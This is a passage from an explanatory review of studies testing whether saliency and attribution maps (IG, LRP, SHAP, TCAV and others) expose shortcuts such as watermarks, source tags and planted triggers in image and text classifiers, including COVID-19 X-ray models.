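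Then they used non-uniform shifts. They drew a cat by hand and calculated which constant image to add to the data to make the cat appear in the gradient times input map. They limited the shift to ±0.3 so that the digit remained visible. The predictions didn't change, but gradient times input, LRP and IG with either baseline now showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. PatternAttribution was unaffected because it uses covariances, and adding a constant doesn't change those.

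IG fails here when the user recodes the data but keeps the baseline's old numbers. In the format from −1 to 0, zero stands for white, so a zero baseline compares the digit with a white image instead of a black one. If the user recodes the baseline in the same way as the data, IG gives the same map as before, even with the hidden cat. This requires knowing how the data was prepared, which the user of a finished model may not know. Kindermans and colleagues add that a person would notice a cat in the map of a digit, but might not notice a similar distortion in a map for a sound or text model.

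### The source tag on pictures of horses

The most famous success of a heatmap involves an artifact that nobody had planted. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model, with a deep network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. On some of the horse pictures, however, LRP highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier, where a tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class.

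To test the suspicion, Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures. The Fisher vector classifier's evidence for a horse became much weaker, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

To avoid inspecting thousands of heatmaps by hand, they wrote a program, SpRAy, that sorts them into groups with similar layouts. It found four groups for the horse class: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. It also showed that the deep network used plain blue filling around aeroplanes as evidence for an aeroplane, which the researchers had missed. Software had added the filling to the borders of pictures that weren't square, because the network accepts only square pictures. Changing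 the filling strongly affected the network's output.

The cutting and pasting prove that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. The heatmap's contribution is less certain. The deep network's heatmap did not highlight the tag on the same pictures, so a visible tag isn't always highlighted. But the two models differed in many ways besides their reliance on the tag. A fair control would be a second Fisher vector classifier trained on equally many tags, spread evenly over the classes. If its heatmap also highlighted the tag, the highlighting in the original heatmap would not have been evidence of a shortcut.

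### The same watermark in three training sets

Clark and colleagues ran this control with their photographs of cats and dogs. They compared the confounded training set (watermarks on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats) with the balanced one (watermarks on half of each) and one without watermarks. The watermark, a light Q-shaped logo with some text, covered about an eighth of the picture's pixels. For each set, they trained convolutional networks on five random splits of the data, using five random starting points per split.

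The networks' AUROC, here the probability of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture, shows what they had learned:

| Training set | Confounded test pictures | Balanced test pictures | Test pictures without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row leaves little doubt that the confounded networks used the watermark as a shortcut. The balanced networks did equally well on all three kinds of test picture, so they had learned to handle the watermark without it skewing their predictions.

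Next, the researchers made two versions of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and explained each network's output for both using five attribution methods. These were IG and its close relative Gradient SHAP, both with a zero baseline; LRP-ε; LRP-αβ, with the settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used for a deep network; and Deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation. For comparison, they added two "maps" that do not depend on the network: the picture itself and the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours.

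Their measure is the average importance of a pixel in the watermark's area divided by the average importance of a pixel in the whole picture. A value of 2 means that pixels in this area get twice the average. The first three columns below show the measure's averages for dog pictures with the watermark. The values for cats are similar or somewhat higher. The last two columns show how much of the measure's variation over all test pictures depends on whether the picture has the watermark and on whether the network's training set was confounded or balanced.

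| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training | Explained by the watermark's presence | Explained by confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 45% | 2% |
| IG | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 54% | 3% |
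| Laplace filter | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 39% | 0% |
| The picture itself | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 51% | 0% |

All five methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. They assigned it the most importance for the networks trained without watermarks, which could not have learned anything about it. Results were similar when the watermark appeared in a random place in each picture.

Results for pictures without a watermark support the same conclusion. A missing watermark is also a clue in the confounded set, so if importance followed information, IG should also highlight the area where the watermark would be. IG gave that area 1.11 times the average importance for dog pictures, hardly more than the 1.04 for the balanced networks. Clark and colleagues conclude that importance mostly follows salience, which is how much a structure stands out through its brightness or sharp edges.

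The figures of 2% and 3% understate the effect of training because they pool marked and unmarked pictures, and the watermark itself causes most of the variation in that pool. For marked dog pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that whether training was confounded or balanced explains about 12% of the variation for IG and 21% for LRP-αβ. The maps therefore depend somewhat on what the network learned.

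The difference between confounded and balanced networks is too small to diagnose a network from one map. If one random watermarked dog picture is explained with a confounded network and another with a balanced one, the same rough calculation suggests that IG gives the watermark more relative importance in the confounded case about 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The published scores are averages over five networks, so single maps would probably do worse. By contrast, for a confounded network, a random marked picture gets a higher value than a random unmarked one about 99% of the time.

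None of this proves that the maps are unfaithful to the networks. The networks trained without watermarks did worse on marked pictures, with an AUROC of 0.87 on the balanced test pictures instead of 0.90, so the unfamiliar mark must have affected their outputs. The balanced networks may have used the mark's background pixels as suppressors. Clark and colleagues do not report how far the watermark moved the output for each picture, so we cannot judge whether the maps gave it too much importance. Their result does show that a bright watermark in a map is not enough to infer that the network has learned to associate the watermark with a class.

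### Swapping light and dark

The watermark brightens the picture and adds edges, and either change could lead a map to assign it importance. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour encoding, in which 0 is the lightest value and 1 the darkest. The pictures look the same to a person, and the newly trained networks performed almost the same as before. The Laplace filter also gives the same absolute values, because inverting the encoding only reverses the sign of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

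The swap greatly changes IG scores when the baseline is zero. In a linear model, a pixel's score is its weight times its value. A light pixel of value 0.9 becomes 0.1 in the new encoding, and a model that computes the same function has the weight −w instead of w. The pixel's score changes from 0.9w to −0.1w, which is nine times smaller in absolute value, while the size of the gradient stays the same.

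At its most opaque, the watermark raises a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.9 in the standard encoding, which makes the pixel's score 1.8 times as large, from 0.5w to 0.9w. In the inverted encoding, the same watermark lowers the pixel from 0.5 to 0.1, which makes the score one fifth as large.

The experiment largely supported this. With inverted colours, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, for all three kinds of network. IG did the same for the confounded and balanced networks but showed no clear difference for the networks trained without watermarks. All three methods multiply by the pixel value or do something close to it. (LRP-ε equals gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases.) Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present, as the Laplace filter did,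 which suggests that these two methods respond more to edges.

Brightness only partly explains the IG results, too. If the average gradients were equally large everywhere, IG's value for marked dog pictures in the standard encoding would match the picture's own value, 1.39. It was 1.64 to 2.31, so the networks' gradients must also have been larger than average on the watermark.

As in the constant-shift test, the swap changes which picture the baseline represents. Zero is black in one encoding and white in the other, and a light watermark is far from black but close to white. IG correctly attributes the change in the model's output in both cases, but relative to a different picture. In the linear example, setting the baseline to 1 in the inverted encoding would keep it black and restore the original scores. Clark and colleagues used a baseline of zero throughout, so their experiment shows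 what happens when people use zero without considering the encoding.

### Lightness as the artifact

In their second study, Clark and colleagues manipulated the lightness of whole pictures, whereas a watermark covers only one part. They used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded training set, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter and lightened a quarter of each class. In the baseline set, every picture had the same standard distribution of lightness.

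The confounded networks relied on this shortcut even more heavily than on the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.97 on confounded pictures to 0.64 on balanced ones.

The researchers then measured how much importance each method gave to lightness compared with the average of the three channels. For every method except Deconvolution, this value was higher for lightened pictures than for standard ones and lower for darkened pictures, whichever training set the network came from. For a confounded network, however, darkness indicates an animal as reliably as lightness indicates a vehicle, so both changes should have raised the importance of lightness. A simple explanation is again multiplication by the input. The average lightness was one third in darkened pictures and two thirds in lightened ones, so if the gradients stayed the same, the lightness scores would be twice as high in the lightened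 pictures.

Deconvolution came closest to distinguishing the confounded networks from the others. For the confounded networks, it gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and lightened pictures than in standard ones, and for the other networks it showed no noticeable difference. But it failed to separate the networks in the watermark study, so this result doesn't show that it reliably detects shortcuts. LRP-αβ also showed some effect of training, with a wider gap between dark and light pictures for the confounded networks.

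### How far the watermark results reach

Clark and colleagues tested one type of network, a fairly small convolutional one, with each method's default settings. They used the defaults to stay consistent with Lapuschkin and colleagues and because users with real data usually lack the known answers needed to tune a method to find class-related structures. Other networks or settings could give different results. For example, the heatmap for the deep network of Lapuschkin and colleagues gave little importance to the source tag, a visible artifact.

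They also took the absolute value of every score before measuring anything. In the randomization tests, the signs were the part of the IG scores that depended most on the weights. A confounded network treats the watermark as evidence for a dog, so its signed scores for the dog output might be mostly positive on the watermark, while a balanced network's scores might cancel out. Signed maps could therefore separate the two kinds of network better than the published figures suggest, but the study doesn't show whether they do.

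Plain gradient saliency was not among the five methods. It doesn't multiply by the pixel value, so swapping light and dark can't reverse its map when the networks compute the same function. Kokhlikyan and colleagues' results for IG without the multiplication also suggest that plain gradient maps may depend more on what the network learned. But Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel value either, and the watermark's presence still explained 45% of the variation in its maps. A convolutional network's gradients can also follow edges even without training.

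Finally, the researchers controlled the watermark but not the animals, and they acknowledge that in some pictures a cat's face may have received as much importance as the watermark, or more. A user who looks only at the brightest spot might miss the watermark in those pictures. In most of the maps, though, the watermark would be hard to overlook because it received about twice the average importance.

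## Whether explanations reveal a shortcut the user does not know about

In the watermark studies, the researchers planted the mark themselves, so they knew which pixels to measure. An engineer who receives someone else's trained network may not know whether its training images contained an artifact or what the artifact would look like. She can only look at maps and hope to notice something odd.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

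Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut the user does not know about. They trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart. As the shortcut, they gave the training images of one class a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background.

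To confirm that a network relied on the artifact, they defined a spurious score. For an artifact planted in class j,

spurious score = P(prediction is j with the artifact added, given that it was not j without it)

For example, if a network assigns 100 clean hand X-rays to classes other than the tagged one, and 90 of them switch to the tagged class when the tag is added, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and his co-authors called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts.

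They then compared maps using SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity measure from the randomization tests. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything above 0.75 high. They made four comparisons:

- Known signal: a spurious network's map of an image with the artifact, against an ideal map that marks only the artifact. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern: the spurious and normal networks' maps of clean images. A high value is bad, because a user who sees only clean images gets no warning.
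- False alarm: the two networks' maps of images with the artifact. A high value is bad, because the normal network then appears to have the same shortcut.
- False alarm against the ideal map: the normal network's map of an image with the artifact, against the map that marks only the artifact. A high value is again bad.

In each cell below, the first value is for gradient saliency and the second for IG:

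| Artifact and comparison | Bone age | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.79 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.39 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.59 / 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 / 0.46 | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.77 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.29 / 0.31 |
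| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.38 / 0.35 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.55 / 0.47 |

The spurious networks' maps marked the tag fairly well. A user who already suspected the tag might take this as confirmation, but the normal networks' maps marked it nearly as well in most cases. For gradient saliency on dogs, the normal networks' maps were even closer to the ideal map (0.76 against 0.71). The difference was clearest for IG on bone age (0.67 against 0.46). Results for the stripes were similar.

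The blur hardly showed up in the explanations, even for images that contained it. It covers the whole background and has no outline, so to detect it a user would have to notice that importance was spread over a large, unremarkable area.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. For the tag, they indicate weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the two networks' maps of clean images differed. But an engineer with only one network has no second map to compare, and the difference might not resemble a tag. Two normal networks that started from different random weights might differ just as much, and the published tables do not include that comparison.

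### Why a clean image cannot show the tag

There is a simpler reason to expect failure on clean images. Let s be the evidence from the bones, let t₁ and t₂ be the brightness of two strokes of the tag, and compare two networks:

f(s, t₁, t₂) = s + 3 ReLU(t₁ + t₂ − 1)

g(s, t₁, t₂) = s

The network f adds 3 to the score when it finds both strokes, while g ignores them. With a black baseline, the maps are:

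| Image | Gradient of f | IG of f | Gradient and IG of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tag, (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| With the tag, (1, 1, 1) | (1, 3, 3) | (1, 1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0, 0) |

The ReLU in f is inactive near the clean image and along the path from the baseline to it. The two networks are the same function there, so gradient saliency and IG must give them the same map, and examining more clean images would not distinguish them.

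Real networks don't always keep the tag so separate from everything else. If f were s + 3t, for instance, its gradient would be 3 at the tag's usual position even in an image with no tag, but the engineer would see only a bright spot in an empty corner. A network that can rely on the tag may also learn less about bones, which would change its maps of clean images, but the maps wouldn't show why.

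The user also has to compute the map for the right class. Adebayo and his co-authors advise using the class that the artifact favours and images that contain the artifact. A user who doesn't know about the artifact doesn't know which class it favours either, and would have to check every class.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and his co-authors also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some got an explicit warning about possible artifacts and others did not. The median answers were:

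| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user names, such as the tag. It was the only explanation that led participants to reject the spurious network, and only after a warning. This makes sense because a user has to think of the tag before TCAV can test for it.

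The researchers conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been warned. SmoothGrad had some effect, since the median rating for the spurious network was 3 with its maps and 4 without any explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital given that rating by its reviewers might well use the network. The study did not include plain gradient saliency or IG, so it provides little evidence of how people would have done with those maps.

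### Whether a computer can read what people cannot

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain the information even if people can't see it. They replaced the human with a second network that classifies each map as coming from a spurious or a normal network. Its accuracy is the method's Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% is chance level.

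For each artifact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. The second network learned from the maps of 70 networks of each kind, and they tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each. The artifacts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. They used two datasets, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (objects in a simple room). With IG maps, the accuracies were:

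| Artifact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, clean images of other classes | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, clean images of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The "other classes" are those whose training images did not contain the artifact. Even for these classes, the map of a clean image revealed whether the network had learned a shortcut, almost perfectly so on 3dshapes. But a person would see nothing unusual in those maps. Learning the shortcut had changed how the networks responded to images unrelated to it, so the function f above is too simple a model of them.

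Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the SSIM measures. They constructed a set of ideal maps, which mark the stripe only for spurious networks, and a set of pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, they scored 0.991 and 0.996 respectively. But Adebayo and his co-authors had found an SSIM close to zero for pairs of random images. The constant C in the SSIM formula may explain the difference, because it pushes every value towards 1 when the maps vary little compared with it. If so, the measure depends heavily on how a researcher scales the maps, and a rule of thumb from one study can't be applied to another.

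The reply shows that shortcuts can leave traces in IG maps of clean images, but not that anyone can use those traces to find an unknown shortcut. The second network learned from 140 labelled networks, half of which relied on the same artifact it then had to detect. Someone who can produce such a collection already knows the artifact, and could instead add it to some images and compute the spurious score. A more convincing test would train the detector on networks that rely on squares or stripes, then try it on networks that rely on noise.

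The traces may also have little to do with the artifact itself. A network that can solve part of its task with a stripe may learn the shapes less thoroughly, and the detector could be responding to that. Detection would still be a useful warning that something is wrong, but it wouldn't help identify the problem.

Security researchers have used similar detectors to find trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a network so that a particular trigger, such as a sticker on a street sign, causes a chosen wrong answer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for trojaned networks using features of their attributions. In a round on networks that detect malicious PDF files, it reached an AUROC of up to 0.99. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) describes a method that needs neither the trigger nor any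 image that contains it. The method scores neurons inside the network rather than pixels, because the neurons that respond to a trigger also contribute to the target class on clean images. That result makes a general detector more plausible, although a trojan tends to be an unusually strong association and an accidental shortcut may produce a weaker signal.

### Artifacts with no clear outline

A network may ignore an artifact in its training data and learn the real features, in which case its attribution map should not highlight the artifact. Zhou and colleagues ruled out this possibility in an experiment with photographs of similar bird species. They assigned the labels at random, so that the birds no longer predicted them. They then altered part of every photograph in the positive class by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A network can do better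 than chance on such data only by using the alteration.

The experiment used 100 trained networks, 70% of which got more than 95% of the test images right. For these, the score was the share of a map's total absolute importance that fell within the region the alteration could affect, which was expected to be close to 100%. None of the five methods (gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently scored that high. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. The experiment did not include integrated gradients.

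Watermarks were often easier to find than their absence, so if a network bases a negative prediction on a missing watermark, the map may give no hint of the reason. Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the alterations were. Only SHAP on watermarks clearly improved as visibility increased, and no method reliably found the faint alterations that a user would most need help finding.

In a further experiment, they kept each original label with probability r, so that the birds became partly informative again. They then used Shapley values to work out how much credit the artifact deserves. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, the artifact alone gives 1, and the birds alone give at most r. Averaged over the two orders in which these could become available, the artifact adds at least

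½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = ½(1.5 − r)

The total gain in accuracy is 0.5, so the artifact's share is at least 1.5 − r. At r = 0.8, for example, the artifact should get at least 70% of the importance. Gradient saliency stayed within this range only for watermarks, and only in images that had one.

The requirement that nearly all importance fall inside the altered region is too strict for some of these artifacts. A network can judge whether a patch is unusually bright by comparing it with the rest of the photograph, which makes the surroundings a suppressor. A faithful map would then have to mark the surroundings as well. This objection is weaker for watermarks, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the image, yet most methods failed to meet the requirement for watermarks too.

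Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test a method before anyone relies on it, by training networks that have to use a known artifact and checking that the method highlights it. The watermark studies suggest also training networks for which the artifact does not help with prediction, to see whether the method highlights it there too.

An artifact in text can be as inconspicuous as the word "the". Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network trained on these reviews was over 97% accurate. They then examined its attention weights, which people sometimes read as attributions. These weights control how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a review. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect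 them.

Gradient-based methods also have this problem. According to Adebayo and colleagues, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) used a similar procedure to test several attribution methods on text classifiers. How well a method worked depended on the task, the kind of shortcut and other properties of the dataset. A user who doesn't know the shortcut therefore can't know which method would be best at finding it.

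### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested the maps on an easier task. They planted triggers in ImageNet classifiers, including a smiley that caused the label "bullfrog" and a clownfish that caused the label "albatross". These two worked more than 90% of the time. Each trigger was a patch covering about 8% of the picture, and the researchers calculated maps only for pictures that contained one.

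The study compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector, scoring each map by its correlation with the true outline of the patch. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector on both networks. Gradient saliency and four other methods, not including integrated gradients, did modestly better than it on average.

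The correlation is a strict measure. A network might recognise the smiley by its eyes and mouth, and a map that marked only those would get a mediocre score even though it showed the user all she needed. But the edge detector is scored the same way and uses no information about the network, so for most of these methods a user could have learned about as much by looking for conspicuous objects in the picture. Casper and colleagues add that occlusion has known weaknesses with very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that work together.

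### The case of COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and examined what they had learned. They assembled their training data in the usual way, combining 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital with 408 positive ones collected from scientific publications and websites. Because the source of an X-ray determined its label, a network could use any systematic difference between the two sources to tell positive X-rays from negative ones.

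The networks lost about half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Saliency maps helped explain why. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these letters differed between the two sources. The maps also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the region around the shoulders.

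Besides examining saliency maps, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between positive and negative X-rays, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image, where they appeared more often in the source of the positive X-rays, also raised the predicted odds.

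They also looked for possible shortcuts by training image generators to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back. These generators often added or removed laterality markers, so they would probably have found the markers without saliency maps. Still, the maps pointed to the right place, and the swap confirmed it.

The study by DeGrave and colleagues is good evidence that saliency maps can help find a shortcut nobody planted. It doesn't show that a highlighted marker usually means a shortcut, because the study had no comparison network for which the markers were uninformative. Without the marker swap, the maps would have been consistent with a network that merely responds to bright letters.

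Other researchers have drawn conclusions from the maps alone. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports gradient maps that highlight heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, and describes these as possible shortcuts. *On the Use of Deep Learning for Imaging-Based COVID-19 Detection* instead expresses confidence that the network relies on relevant features, because four Grad-CAM maps highlighted the lungs. This second inference is riskier because a highlighted lung may persuade someone to stop looking for shortcuts, when a highlighted wire would have prompted them to investigate.

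### When the map looks right and the network is wrong

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network whose saliency maps highlight the right part of an image will also work on other data, in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They built two X-ray datasets with shortcuts. In one, most of the patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital and most of the healthy patients from another. In the other, most of the pneumonia patients were X-rayed from one side (front or back) and most of the healthy patients from the other. The test images reversed each relationship, so a network that relied on the shortcut would do badly.

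They then tried several ways of steering networks towards the medically relevant region. One, called GradMask, penalises gradients outside the region during training. Another, ActDiff, penalises any difference between the network's internal response to the full image and its response to a copy with the pixels outside the region shuffled. A third simply trains on such shuffled copies. To score a map, they took as many top-ranked pixels as the region contains and divided the overlap between the two by their combined area. The averages over ten networks were:

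| Training | Enlarged heart: AUROC | Enlarged heart: overlap of IG map | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap of IG map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled copies | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary, no shortcut in the data | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

On the heart data, ActDiff improved the maps far more than the predictions. Its maps overlapped with the region more than those of the network trained without a shortcut (0.58 against 0.42), but its AUROC was lower (0.73 against 0.93). Among the networks trained with the shortcut on the pneumonia data, ActDiff had the best predictions but the worst IG maps. On the same data, GradMask's gradient maps overlapped with the region as much as those of the network trained without a shortcut (0.17 for both), but its predictions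 were no better than chance.

A saliency map may fail to reveal a shortcut because the shortcut can lie within the region the user expects the network to use. For example, X-rays from two hospitals may differ in contrast or sharpness everywhere, including over the heart, so a network that uses this difference can have a map that looks medically sensible. Viviano and colleagues likewise suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always have a specific location in the image.

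The overlap fell when ordinary training included a shortcut, from 0.42 to 0.33 for the heart and from 0.10 to 0.05 for pneumonia. Shortcuts can therefore lower the overlap on average, although the test images for the two conditions also differed. But a user with only one network couldn't tell from an overlap of 0.33 that it would have been 0.42 without the shortcut.

Viviano and colleagues also found a false alarm in a simpler dataset, where a network had to count crosses and a small box in the corner indicated the correct answer during training. IG maps highlighted the box even for networks trained on copies of the images with the box shuffled out. Those networks could not have learned what the box meant, and they did well when its meaning was reversed.

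*Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary errors instead of planted shortcuts. The study made 1,528 IG maps for three networks, using X-rays on which several radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. Even when a prediction was correct, little of the importance fell inside the boxes, and the highest score for any network was 0.153. When a network named the wrong disease, its map still put more importance on truly abnormal areas than chance would predict. For one network, the map also pointed to the abnormality in 51.4% of the cases where the network missed it.

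Reviewers who saw only those maps could easily have trusted a wrong answer. The audit can't measure how often IG would miss a shortcut, because nobody had established which artifacts these networks used. It does show that a bright patch over diseased tissue is poor evidence that the diagnosis is right. Zain and colleagues recommend such audits as a supplement to ordinary error analysis.

### Adding or removing the suspected artifact

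A user who suspects an artifact can test it without a map by adding it to images that lack it, or removing it from images that have it, and checking whether the prediction changes. Adebayo and his co-authors used this test to decide which networks were spurious. It requires few images when the effect is large. On average, adding the tag to 20 suitable images would switch at least 17 predictions for a network they called spurious, and at most two for one they called normal.

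The test can distinguish cases that have identical maps. The model f(x) = x₁ − x₂ was right both for dataset A, in which x₂ is a suppressor, and for dataset B, in which a website's stamp raises x₂. At the input (1.5, 0.5), the output is 1 and every map is the same for both datasets. The artifact in A is noise that reaches both inputs, so adding one unit of it gives (2.5, 1.5) and the output stays at 1. The stamp in B raises only x₂, by 1.5, so adding it gives (1.5, 2) and the output falls to −0.5, which switches the prediction to the stamped class.

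However, the tester has to add the artifact as it occurs in the world. Raising only x₂ would also change the output in dataset A, and could make a harmless suppressor look like a shortcut. Where possible, adding a stamp to a clean picture is better than removing one, because it avoids the problems described earlier with filling the gap and with redundant stamps. In either case, DeGrave and colleagues' random patches are a useful control, because they show how much any edit of that size changes the network's output.

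Some shortcuts are difficult to add or remove. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, even at new hospitals. If COVID-19 was more common in one sex in the data, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass an external test. No patch of the image contains the patient's sex, so a user would do better to compare the network's errors for men and women than to rely on a saliency map.

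Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, automate the removal test for anything the user can name. Given a word such as "smiling", their program uses a model that links text and images to find 50 pictures that match it. It locates the smile in each picture, covers it and records

change = probability of the class in the original − probability in the covered version

The program can test a long list of concepts, which partly makes up for the user not having a particular shortcut in mind. In one application, several captioning models tended to describe people as men when the picture contained a tie or a toaster, and as women when it contained a cake or a hair dryer. Tokas and colleagues report that their method agreed with the true effects better than two earlier concept-based methods did. They measured those effects by covering the same kinds of regions, which favours their method,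 and they ran a further experiment to address this. A list of words also won't reveal an artifact that nobody would think to name, such as faint sensor noise.

### Finding something to test

A map is most useful before the direct test, when the user does not yet suspect a particular artifact. It can narrow her search from the whole image to a corner or a letter. This works only if the images she examines contain the artifact, the artifact is compact enough to stand out, and she realises that it should not affect the prediction.

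The number of images a user must inspect to find an artifact depends on how common the artifact is. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the study by Lapuschkin and colleagues had a source tag, so a random sample of ten would include at least one tag 89% of the time. Casper and colleagues planted their patches in one of every 3,000 training images. At that rate, a user who inspected 1,000 random images would have only a 28% chance of seeing a given patch.

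A user may notice a visible tag without any map. Casper and colleagues argue that someone who already has the relevant images may learn as much by studying how the network handles them as by looking at maps. In a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues, which Adebayo and his co-authors cite, attribution maps helped people no more than similar training images did. Maps have a greater advantage when a program can sort thousands of them. Using SpRAy, for example, researchers found blue filling around aeroplanes that they had overlooked.

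She could also search by occlusion, which repeats the removal test across the whole image. Viviano and colleagues divided each X-ray into a 15 × 15 grid and blanked one square at a time, which takes 225 runs of the network. IG takes a similar amount of computation, usually 20 to 300 gradient computations. A gradient map needs only one, so it is the fastest way to get a first list of possible shortcuts from a large collection of images.

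A user whose images don't contain the artifact needs a method that generates new images. Casper and colleagues tested several methods that construct pictures or patches to make a network give a particular answer. They concluded that these were more useful than attribution while needing less to work from, though they left much room for improvement. One of their own methods searches 265,457 pieces of natural images for those that affect the network most like an artificial attack, then pastes them into other pictures to check the effect. Using it, they found that adding a cat can make a classifier mistake an envelope for a carton.
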